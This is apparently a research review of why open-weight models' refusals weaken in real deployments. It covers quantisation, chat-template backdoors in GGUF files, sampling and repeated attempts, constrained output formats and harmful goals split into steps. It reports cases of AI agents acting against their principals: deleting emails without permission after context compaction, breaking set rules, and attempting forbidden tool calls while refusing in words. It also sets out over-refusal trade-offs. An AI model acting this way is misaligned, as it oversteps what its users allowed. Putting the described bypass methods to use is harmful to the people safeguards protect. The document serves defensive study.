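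To test whether that first token mattered, Yang and colleagues made the models begin their reasoning with a single safety-related word. Harmful replies to a standard set of requests fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama-based model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in a Qwen-based one. The first words still seem to influence the rest of the reply, even in models that no longer start with a refusal.

Whoever controls how a reply begins can often override a refusal. Zhang and colleagues found that this was still true of newer models, including gpt-oss.

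Training for other purposes can also concentrate its changes in the first tokens. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) measured the KL divergence between each model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. For both Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3-14B, it peaked within the first two tokens. The released version of Olmo trained in this way solved 75% of problems on one test, compared with 42% for the base model. Without further training, the base model reached 78% when its reply began with a suitable pair of tokens. Training can therefore change behaviour greatly by making a good opening more likely, provided that the base model can already continue well from it.

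### Base models that refuse

The same may be true of refusals, since some base models refuse harmful requests before any safety fine-tuning. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average the base models refused 48% of them, and the corresponding chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless instructions.

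Only the LLaMA 1 test used no chat template. Its prompts had plain "USER" and "ASSISTANT" labels, whereas Qwen received its usual template and Gemma a slightly altered one. Modern pre-training data also complicates the results, because it can contain ChatGPT's refusals or text that other models wrote. LLaMA 1's web data predates ChatGPT, but the model still refused about half of the harmful instructions, often bluntly or with a claim that it didn't understand. Pythia 12B, an older base model with public training data, had a refusal rate of only 13% in an additional check.

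Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a current model. They gave the Olmo 3 7B base model the XSTest prompts, with "User" and "Assistant" as plain words and no chat template. They sampled eight replies to each prompt, and a separate classifier judged whether each reply was a refusal and whether it was harmful. The model refused 56.3% of unsafe prompts and 5.5% of safe ones, and 27.3% of its replies to unsafe prompts were harmful. The remaining replies to unsafe prompts were neither refusals nor harmful. Olmo's instruction-tuned versions, tested with their own templates, distinguished safe from unsafe prompts better.

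The table adds discriminability, $d'$, calculated from the refusal rates as in the discussion of system prompts. It also includes two tests in which Wang and colleagues fixed the opening of the base model's reply. One opening was an apology, and the other usually led the model to reason before answering.

| Model and format | Harmful or unsafe prompts refused | Harmless or safe prompts refused | $d'$ |
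|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues' base models | 48% | 3% | 1.8 |
| Corresponding chat models | 90% | 3% | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B base, plain labels | 56.3% | 5.5% | 1.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B base, apology first | 99.4% | 89.1% | 1.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B base, reasoning first | 81.9% | 4.2% | 2.6 |

The first two rows are averages over three quite different models, and the two studies used different prompts, so small differences between the rows mean little. Within Kissane and colleagues' study, chat training nearly doubled refusals of harmful instructions without adding refusals of harmless ones, so the models became better at telling the two apart. Starting the reply with an apology made the Olmo base model refuse almost everything, whereas starting with reasoning made it more selective. Starting with reasoning did not help the Qwen3 base models, which refused fewer unsafe prompts with the same opening.

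Olmo's refusals can be traced to its training data, from which Wang and colleagues collected 1,800 documents containing paragraphs that begin with phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". A base model trained on such text can predict a refusal when the prompt looks like a conversation with an assistant.

A model with shallow alignment may still refuse some harmful requests when a program omits the chat markers, because some of this behaviour comes from pre-training and needs only a rough indication of who is speaking. But the base models refused far fewer harmful requests than their chat versions did, so pre-training is a poor substitute for safety training. The experiments also kept some form of dialogue label, whereas a program may send text without any.

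### Templates inside model files

Many programs that run local models use the template in the model file instead of building their own. GGUF, a common format for running models on personal hardware, stores the weights and the template together. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, with 3,130 distinct templates among them. Developers usually release the full-size weights, and other people make most of the smaller GGUF versions that users run.

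A GGUF template is a short program that runs every time the model receives a prompt. Besides arranging messages, it can add instructions, as the default system prompts described earlier show, and it can add them only when certain words appear. The person who packages a file can therefore change how the model behaves without changing the weights the developer released. Fogel and colleagues demonstrated this on 18 models and four kinds of serving software. When an altered template was triggered, the models' accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average, with no measurable loss when it was not triggered. Safety scans on Hugging Face did not flag the altered files.

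Attackers have since used the technique. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) describes scanning 3.27 million public repositories in November 2026 and finding five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. The models' altered templates added instructions that never appeared in the chat window, and some of these were meant to make agents run an attacker's commands.

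Five models are a tiny share of what Hugging Face hosts, and their templates were used to spread malware, not to suppress refusals. Harmless differences between templates may affect refusal rates more often, but the count of 3,130 does not show how many do. Someone who measures refusals on the official weights has tested one template, and a program that loads another person's GGUF file may use a different one. Fogel and colleagues note that a template can also carry safety instructions that are harder for a user to get around than an ordinary system prompt. An operator who controls the machine can still replace the template.

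### Training refusals to go deeper

Qi and colleagues also tried to make refusals depend less on the opening words of a reply. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 safety examples, many of which contained the start of a harmful answer followed by a refusal. They also included ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general ability. When a reply already began with harmful text, the original model produced harmful content in 42% to 57% of cases, depending on the length of that text. The retrained model did so in 3% to 5%. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

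The improvement fades in longer replies. Zhang and colleagues gave a version of Gemma 2 9B with this kind of training replies that already contained 500 tokens of harmful text. It refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases across four sets of requests, compared with at most 1.3% for the original model. Qi and colleagues' examples had at most 100 tokens of harmful text before the refusal, which may explain why protection weakens further on. The extra training did not increase over-refusal on safe XSTest prompts, of which the trained model refused 12.8% and the original 14.0%.

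Zhang and colleagues' own method goes further by checking the reply at intervals as the model writes it. Each check uses the model's activations at a reinserted assistant marker. The method produced refusals in nearly 100% of cases at every length tested. But it runs in the serving stack, like a provider's filter, so it protects only where the operator installs it.

For reasoning models, some methods have much worse side effects. Yang and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen3-8B. STAR-1, SafePath and SafeChain train the model's weights, while their own method, SafeToken, trains one artificial token that the serving stack places at the start of the reply. The first two columns give the share of replies that a classifier judged harmful. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

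| Qwen3-8B version | Harmful replies, plain requests | Harmful replies, jailbreaks | Safe prompts refused | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8% | 39.8% | 1.6% | 82.8 |
| STAR-1 | 0.0% | 5.5% | 44.8% | 73.1 |
| SafePath | 1.9% | 14.7% | 9.2% | 83.1 |
| SafeToken | 0.0% | 16.4% | 11.2% | 78.5 |
| SafeChain | 38.3% | 40.1% | 4.8% | 81.8 |

STAR-1 gave the strongest protection, but the model then refused nearly half of the safe prompts and lost almost ten points on MMLU. SafeChain made the model considerably worse on plain harmful requests. SafePath looks like the best compromise for Qwen3-8B, but it raised refusals of safe prompts from 5.2% to 74.8% on the Llama-based reasoning model, so its side effects depend heavily on the model. SafePath and SafeToken also act on the start of the reasoning, so they make good use of the opening's influence without removing it.

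Using the same wording in every training example can cause over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on explanations of why a request was unsafe, then repeated the training with "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation. The phrase has nothing to do with safety, but models trained with it refused more harmless requests. They had apparently learned to associate it with refusing. Varying the openings might therefore reduce over-refusal as well as dependence on a particular phrase.

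Two other designs aim to spread safety training more widely. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request before it commits to an answer. The divergence due to safety training then extends over the whole assessment and is greatest near the decision. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) gradually switches off the neurons most responsible for refusals during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without them. On four Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, this reduced the success of some attacks by up to 90% and largely preserved general ability. This method addresses dependence on a few neurons, though, which may differ from dependence on a format. Testing these retrained models with missing or damaged chat markers would show whether they still refuse when a program builds a prompt incorrectly.

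## Compression, sampling and repeated attempts on local servers

After the chat template turns the messages into text, the serving stack generates a reply using settings chosen by the person who set it up. These settings determine how precisely the weights are stored, how much text the model can read at once, how randomly it picks each token and which tokens are allowed. Each setting can change whether a model refuses, even when nobody has tried to remove its refusals.

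### What publicly reachable servers run

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models. By default, only software on the same machine can reach it, but changing one setting exposes it to the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 survey by SentinelLABS, describes 293 days of scans carried out with Censys, a company that maps internet-connected machines. The scans found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries. Of these, 36% appeared only once, while the 13% that appeared more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of all observations.

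The servers mostly ran the same few models. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 were the top three families by every measure, and models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common size. Compressed formats with about 4 bits per weight made up 72% of those observed, compared with 19% for 16-bit formats, and 48% of servers had a model in the 4-bit format Q4_K_M. Over 48% of servers advertised support for tool calls.

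At least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, used a standard "uncensored" system prompt that removes safety instructions. The true number is probably higher, because SentinelLABS could count only the system prompts that servers revealed. The survey gives no refusal rates, but it shows that a program without suitable hardware of its own may be able to use somebody else's server, usually without a provider's filters or monitoring.

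In an earlier scan, Censys' *Ollama Drama* counted about 10,600 exposed servers, but only 1,500 of them replied to at least one of two harmless test questions. Private servers, which scans can't reach, may have different settings from exposed ones.

### Storing the weights at lower precision

Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantisation saves memory by storing them with fewer bits. A simple 4-bit method rounds each weight to the nearest of sixteen values. If those values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, an error of −0.034. If each group of 64 weights also shares 32 bits of scaling information, the average is 4 + 32/64 = 4.5 bits per weight. A model with 8 billion parameters then needs about 4.5 gigabytes instead of 16.

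Rounding errors from quantisation slightly change every calculation that follows, so they could also change whether a model refuses a request. Quantisation methods differ in how they choose the rounded values. AWQ and GPTQ, for instance, use sample text to choose them. In the names of GGUF formats, such as Q4_K_M, the number gives the approximate bit width.

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, put 1,067 questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They had picked questions that GPT-4o rated as likely to draw a refusal. A judge model that agreed with human raters 92% of the time labelled the following shares of answers as safe:

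| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 70.1% |

Compression with QUIK made no real difference to Llama's safety but gave Mistral its worst 4-bit result. Bit width doesn't reliably predict safety either, since Llama was safer with 2-bit AQLM than with 4-bit QUIP#. Five human raters who checked some of the Llama results judged 7.4% of the original model's answers unsafe, compared with 7.8% for 4-bit QUIK and 13.5% for 2-bit QUIP#. The 2-bit QUIP# version also produced gibberish or repetition 6.3% of the time.

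Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, measured refusals more directly by sending plain harmful requests to 51 versions of six models with up to about seven billion parameters. The table shows the largest rise or fall in refusal rate that each format caused in any model.

| Format | Approximate bit width | Largest change in refusal rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
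| Q8_0 | 8 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 51.4 |

The GGUF formats had little effect on refusals down to 4 bits, but AWQ and GPTQ, also at 4 bits, sometimes removed most of a model's refusals. The worst losses were in the smallest models, such as the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Ordinary quality checks would have missed many of these losses, because in seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, refusals fell by at least 12 points while a standard score for text quality stayed within two points of the original or rose.

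Quantisation can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared 16-bit and 4-bit copies of three small models. On 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0% of the time at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in a similar style, so it was not better at recognising harm. In another test, which started each reply with compliant words, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B went on to harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. By Kaya's own labels, this increase was 19 points, with a wide margin of error. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test, and neither did any 8-bit copy once Kaya corrected for the number of comparisons.

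Kaya then tested whether any errors of the same size would have reduced compliance as much. The control copies had errors as large as the real rounding errors but in a different pattern, either random noise or the real errors shuffled. Six such copies of Llama complied 1.1 points less often on average, compared with a 10.3-point drop in the real 4-bit copy. Reversing the sign of every rounding error appeared to reverse the effect. Halving the errors still reduced compliance by 5.8 points, although it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless text. The drop in compliance therefore depended on the particular errors in that copy.

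Audits disagree even about the same model and compression method. Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused plain harmful requests about 21 percentage points less often than the original, while Kaya's GPTQ copy of the same model complied with jailbreak prompts about 5 points less often. The two audits used different prompts and different software to make the copies, which could explain the disagreement.

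Both studies found little change with Q4_K_M, the format on nearly half of the exposed servers. Kaya's two tests gave shifts of −1.2 and +2.5 points, neither significant. This is fairly reassuring, but Kadadekar's screening rejected one of six Q4_K_M copies, and both studies used small models. Anyone who depends on a model's refusals should test the exact file they use.

### Short context limits and lost instructions

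A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, including its reply, and a higher limit takes more memory. According to Ollama's *Context length*, the default is about 4,000 tokens on a machine with less than 24 gibibytes of graphics memory, although Ollama recommends at least 64,000 for agents.

Serving stacks handle overlong prompts differently. In an example from Docker's *How to solve the context size issues with context packing*, a local server with a limit of 8,192 tokens returns an error for a prompt of 8,860. According to its source code, Ollama 0.5.13 instead drops messages until the rest fit, but always keeps the system messages and the latest message. Truncation leaves the refusal training in the model's weights intact, but it can remove an instruction in an early user message or earlier turns that would have revealed the purpose of a later request.

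Agents reach the context limit quickly because every tool result adds text, so many agent programs replace older messages with a short summary, a step called compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then some harmless work, and finally a request that would break the rule. No model broke a rule that was still in the conversation. After compaction, the overall violation rate was 30%. The rate was 59% for the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 30% for Qwen3.6-27B and 0% for GLM-5.1. GLM did well because its own summaries usually kept the rule. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke rules in 53% of runs.

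Chen also compared arbitrary company rules with bans on things that models often decline anyway, such as deleting a production database. Compaction raised violations by 50 points for the company rules but by only 6 for the bans. Violations did not rise when the rule was in a system message that compaction did not change.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a method close to plain truncation that keeps only the five latest turns. This method preserved almost none of the instructions placed at the start of long conversations. The researchers also told a gpt-oss-120b agent to suggest emails for deletion but to delete nothing until told to. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without permission in 30 of them afterwards. The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28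 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 in which the summary kept the instruction.

In another constructed test, *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents crossed their set limits in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the limits and in none when it kept them. The evidence from real work is weaker. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined recorded coding sessions and found that agents broke 7 of 24 dropped rules (29%) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Another 24 dropped rules never became relevant again.

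Some serving software also saves memory by discarding part of the KV cache, the stored results of the model's calculations on earlier tokens. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) reports that this weakens some instructions in a prompt more than others.

These studies mostly measure whether a model follows rules it was given, and none compares refusals of plainly harmful requests before and after truncation on a local server. Chen's 6-point figure suggests truncation would have little effect on refusals in models with strong refusal training. The effect could be much larger in a model like the early Mistral 7B, which depended on a safety prompt, if the server cut off that prompt.

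### Temperature and random seeds

At each step the model gives every token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the serving stack turns the scores into probabilities using a temperature $T$:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. Suppose that at $T = 1$ a reply opens with a refusal 95% of the time and with compliance 5% of the time. At $T = 0.5$ the chance of a compliant opening falls to 0.3%, and at $T = 2$ it rises to 19%. At $T = 0$ the stack always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

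The stack draws tokens using pseudo-random numbers generated from a starting number called the seed. Many stacks also exclude the least likely tokens. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) lists a local server's default settings, one of which removes any token less than 5% as probable as the most likely one. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 97% and the alternative has 3%, a server with this setting never picks the alternative at that point.

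Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, and no system prompt. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, the 20 replies to a request did not all get the same label for 18% to 28% of requests.

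Many of these flips were between refusal and partial help. When Larsen combined partial help with refusal, the average share of requests that flipped fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Flips also varied by subject, with unstable labels for 89% of requests for copyrighted text, 22% of hacking requests and none of the requests about self-harm. The overall figure therefore overstates how often a model's responses to dangerous requests flip.

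Higher temperatures produced more flips. The share of requests with mixed labels across five seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 4.9% to 12.6% for Gemma 3 12B. Some flips at temperature 0 came from the judge, which occasionally gave different labels to identical replies. Despite the extra flips, the overall compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1, perhaps because some replies became incoherent. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made Llama-based models more harmful but had no discernible effect on Mistral-based ones.

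Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took prompts that seven open-weight models refused under greedy decoding and sampled new replies at a more extreme setting, a temperature of 2. On average, 91.9% of the new replies were still refusals, but over ten samples, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts produced at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal. Some of the prompts were harmless, so not every such reply was a failure.

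Howard and colleagues also built a safeguard that first generates the start of a greedy reply. If that reply is a refusal, the safeguard returns it. Otherwise, it samples as usual. This raised the share of preserved refusals to 98.3% and added 2% to 4% to the typical response time for other prompts.

### What repeated attempts add

A program can exploit this variation by resending a refused prompt. Suppose a model complies with a particular prompt with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of a refusal is $1-p$ on one attempt and $(1-p)^n$ on all $n$, so

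$$P(\text{at least one compliant reply}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

A model that refuses 95% of the time ($p = 0.05$) has a probability of $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$ of complying at least once in 20 attempts ($n = 20$).

That calculation needs the compliance rate for the particular prompt, but a benchmark usually reports an average over many prompts. The average is not enough because repeated attempts at one prompt tend to have the same outcome. If 5% of prompts always succeed and the rest never do, the average is 5%, but retrying a failed prompt never works. The table compares three invented cases with the same average.

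| How compliance is spread across prompts | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt succeeds 5% of the time | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| One prompt in five succeeds 25% of the time, the rest never | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| One prompt in twenty always succeeds, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

For a given average, the formula gives the highest possible result, and any variation between prompts lowers it. Real models vary a great deal. Larsen's data contain 3,504 combinations of a prompt and a model, and the published labels imply an average compliance rate of about 6%. If every combination had that rate, about 71% of them would have produced a compliant reply within 20 attempts. In fact only 454 did, or 13%. Howard and colleagues' results point the same way. An average loss of 8.1% of refusals per sample would predict at least one loss for 57% of prompts over ten samples,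 well above the 14.5% to 38.2% they observed. (This comparison is rougher, because the 8.1% includes garbled replies and the observed range does not.)

Retrying helped in Larsen's tests, but much less than the simple formula would suggest. Twenty attempts roughly doubled the share of successful requests, from 6% to 13%. The requests that succeeded usually did so early. For the 454 combinations, the median expected number of attempts before the first success was two.

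Twenty attempts can miss a prompt that succeeds only rarely. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per attempt has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, but a 99.996% chance in 1,000. An unattended program can easily make 1,000 attempts, so a request that a model has refused 20 times in a row may still succeed later. Retries can also help a legitimate program when a model wrongly refuses a harmless item.

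At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), resending a prompt may just return the same reply. Kaya regenerated 100 greedy replies from each of two models and got identical text every time. Larsen generated five greedy replies per prompt on a server that processed requests in batches. All five were identical for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B but only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. The replies probably varied because of tiny differences in the graphics chip's arithmetic.

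### Formats with no place for a refusal

Programs need output they can parse, so many serving stacks can force a reply into a fixed format. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the method, called constrained decoding, in which the stack works out at each step which tokens would keep the output valid and sets the probability of all others to zero. Developers usually describe the format in JSON Schema, a standard language for specifying fields and their permitted values. In *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), constrained decoding sped up generation by as much as 50%.

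If the required output format has no place for a refusal, the model cannot give one. Suppose a program asks for a risk rating and permits only "high" or "low". Without this constraint, the model would begin a refusal with a probability of 98%, write "high" with 1.5% and "low" with 0.5%. The constraint removes the refusal and rescales the other two probabilities to 75% and 25%. The program receives a valid rating, with no indication that the model would almost certainly have refused.

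This is a fault in the format's design, and it also affects harmless work. A model that lacks the information for a rating can't report that either. *ExtractBench* (2026) finds that accuracy can fall when commercial services enforce a complex format, and suggests that strict enforcement leaves "no room for graceful degradation".

The remedy is to add a refusal field, such as a status of "answered" or "declined", and to make the answer optional when the status is "declined". The status should come before the answer, because a model generates text in order and cannot revise what it has already written. A format with a free-text field can already hold a refusal, but the program may store it as data.

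It is uncertain how much a refusal field would help. In the image tests by Shayegani and colleagues, permission to return placeholder coordinates did little to restore refusals, but those tests relied on instructions in the prompt. A direct test would compare responses to the same harmful requests in free text, in a strict format, and in a strict format with a refusal field. Even an effective field would protect only programs whose developers included it, and malware developers have no reason to do so.

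## Harmful goals divided into steps by agents and malware

A program can pursue a harmful goal without stating it to the model by breaking the goal into steps and sending the model a prompt for each one in turn. Many of those steps look like ordinary work. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most single requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten agent tasks that lacked openly malicious wording. The difference could come from hiding the goal, giving the model tools, or both.

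### What one step reveals

A backup tool and ransomware (malware that makes files unusable and demands payment) might both ask a model for a script that lists the files in a folder. If the two prompts are identical, safety training can't make the model refuse the ransomware and help the backup tool. It can only set how often the model refuses requests like this one. If one in 1,000 programs that send the request is malware, a model that always refused would refuse 999 legitimate programs along with the malicious one, so the model's developer has good reason to train it to answer.

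Dividing a goal into steps also gives the model more chances to refuse. In a hypothetical example, a model refuses a plainly stated harmful request 95% of the time and each of ten ordinary-looking steps 5% of the time. If the refusals are independent, the chance that it refuses at least one step is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$, well below the 95% for the plain request. A refusal may not stop the program, which may be able to resend the step or do without it.

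Experiments on this problem differ in how much of the goal the model receives. Some scatter it through a long text, where the model could still piece it together. Benchmarks for agents usually state it outright. Very few give the model one step and withhold the rest, which is the case that matters most for malware. (When another agent passes the request on, the model's response may also depend on who seems to be asking.)

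### Goals scattered through a long text

The February 2026 study *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested 15 models, six of them open-weight, on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. In one condition the text contained the whole request. In three others it contained only incomplete parts, which the model had to combine to infer the request. The closing question was always neutral. The study also varied the amount of unrelated text around the parts, up to 64,000 tokens.

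A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how fully it met the harmful request, and only a 5 counted as unsafe. The safe answers therefore include partial help and answers that missed the point as well as refusals, so the refusal rate may have been lower than the share of safe answers. The table shows the share of safe answers for the open-weight models, averaged over the three conditions that required inference.

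| Model | Stated outright, no extra text | Inferred, no extra text | Stated outright, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 91% | 98% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 89% | 99% | 48% |
| MiniMax M2 | 100% | 75% | 100% | 54% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100% | 58% | 99% | 45% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 100% | 44% | 100% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 36% | 92% | 26% |

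All six models responded safely to nearly every request stated outright, even in the middle of a long document. The two gpt-oss models also did well when they had to infer the request from a short text, but they lost about half of that protection when the text was long. Qwen3 Next was the only model that gave more safe answers with long texts than with short ones.

Confusion can't explain the unsafe answers, because a model that failed to put the parts together would have given a useless answer, which the judge would have counted as safe. When the researchers repeated the test with harmless goals divided in the same way, gpt-oss-20b worked out the goal in 95% to 100% of cases. The model could evidently infer a request from a text and answer it without treating it as it would have treated a stated request.

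The operator of a private machine chooses the model's reasoning setting, and higher settings produced safer answers. With 64,000 tokens of text, gpt-oss-120b's share of safe answers rose from 12% at the low setting to 40% at medium and 63% at high. With 16,000 tokens at the low setting, 72.7% of gpt-oss-20b's replies were harmful and showed no recognition of the harm in the written reasoning. Another 20.3% were harmful despite such recognition. At the high setting, these figures were 13.0% and 10.0%.

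Extra safety training helped too, but less than its results on direct requests would suggest. The study included two versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, one retrained with SafePath and the other with STAR-1. Yang and colleagues had tested both kinds of training on Qwen3-8B.

| Version | Safe answers, stated outright | Safe answers, inferred | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
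| Original | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| SafePath | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

Both retrained versions were fully safe on direct requests, but when they had to infer the goal, they gave unsafe answers in 18% and 45% of cases, compared with 66% for the original. Some of the improvement may come from refusing more often rather than from recognizing harm better, since a model that refuses about 40% of harmless prompts will also refuse many scattered requests.

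In these tests, a single prompt gave the model all the information it needed. The model has similar access when an agent keeps its instructions, files and tool results in one growing conversation. A program that sends each step in a fresh conversation gives the model less information, so the 18% and 45% figures are not estimates of the failure rate in that case, which could well be higher. For some steps, the text may contain no sign of the harmful goal.

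### Refusal and completed harm in agents

An agent can refuse after it has done part of a harmful task, or accept a task and then fail at it. AgentHarm, a public benchmark of harmful tasks for tool-using agents, therefore measures refusal and harm separately. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes the scoring. A judge model compares each run with a checklist written for that task and gives a harm score from 0 to 1. A second check covers every message the agent wrote during the run and marks the task as refused if any of them contains a refusal.

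*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) also reports the average harm score among runs without a refusal. If $r$ is the refusal rate, the overall harm score is

$$H = (1 - r)\,H_{\text{not refused}} + r\,H_{\text{refused}}$$

Suppose an agent refuses 60% of tasks. Its harm score averages 0.7 when it doesn't refuse and 0.1 when it does, because it sometimes refuses partway through. Its overall score is $H = 0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.34$. A less capable agent that rarely finishes a task might score 0.2 and look safer, even though it never refuses. Its harm score would probably rise if its developer made it more capable.

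Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) report the most recent AgentHarm refusal results for open-weight models in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They gave eight models the same harmful requests under three conditions: in ordinary chat, with tools visible but an instruction to answer in prose, and with an instruction to call a tool. They averaged the results over three wordings of each instruction.

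| Model | Refused in chat | Refused with tools visible | Refused when told to call a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |

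Every model refused less often when told to call a tool than it did in chat, with drops of 16 to 84 percentage points. A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor predictor of the size of its drop. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B refused almost equally often in chat, but when told to call a tool, Llama refused fewer than one in ten requests, while Gemma refused more than three-quarters.

The middle column helps separate causes that Gupta and colleagues' earlier comparison combined. Depending on the model, 23% to 62% of the total fall appeared once the tools were visible, before any instruction to use them. A system prompt that encouraged tool use without offering any tools made little difference.

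The size of these falls is less certain than their direction. A judge model identified refusals in chat, but in the tool conditions Rodríguez and colleagues checked whether the model called one of the functions the task needed. A model that made no such call for another reason, or that gave a harmful answer in prose, would apparently have counted as refusing, so the true falls could be larger. The wording also had to differ between conditions. The paper gives no harm scores, so it is unclear how many of the accepted tasks the models would have completed. AgentHarm's requests are openly harmful, so these results show that refusals can weaken even when the model has been told exactly what the task is for, but they don't show how models respond when the goal is hidden.

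Research agents show a similar effect. In *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific questions, DeepSeek-R1 refused 53.7% of questions when run alone and 12.1% when run inside WebThinker, an open-source framework for long research tasks. The answers it did give inside WebThinker received the highest average harm score of the 31 systems tested. Such a framework changes the prompts, the tools and the number of model calls at once, so the comparison can't show which change mattered.

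*Mind the GAP* recorded 219 cases across six leading models in which a model refused in writing but still attempted a forbidden tool call, even though the system prompt stressed safety. Separate software that checked the calls reduced information leaks in all six models, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. Such software protects people only if the operator chooses to use it.

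### One protein-design project in nine tasks

Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, tested agents on redesigning a viral protein with specialised software, a project with both medical and dangerous uses. They divided the project into one planning task and eight tasks that carry out the plan, and ran each of 15 models ten times on every task. They withheld the details that would matter most for misuse.

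Seven models, all closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, refused every run of every task. Cai and colleagues attribute the refusals to content filtering. The results therefore reflect the companies' services and provide little evidence about how downloaded weights would respond.

Three of the four open-weight models, Kimi K2, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3.2, did not refuse once in 90 runs each. The later Kimi K2.6 had a 94.6% refusal rate in the biology benchmark by Weidener and colleagues. The model may have changed between versions, but the difference adds to the suspicion that a provider's filter produced many of the refusals in that benchmark.

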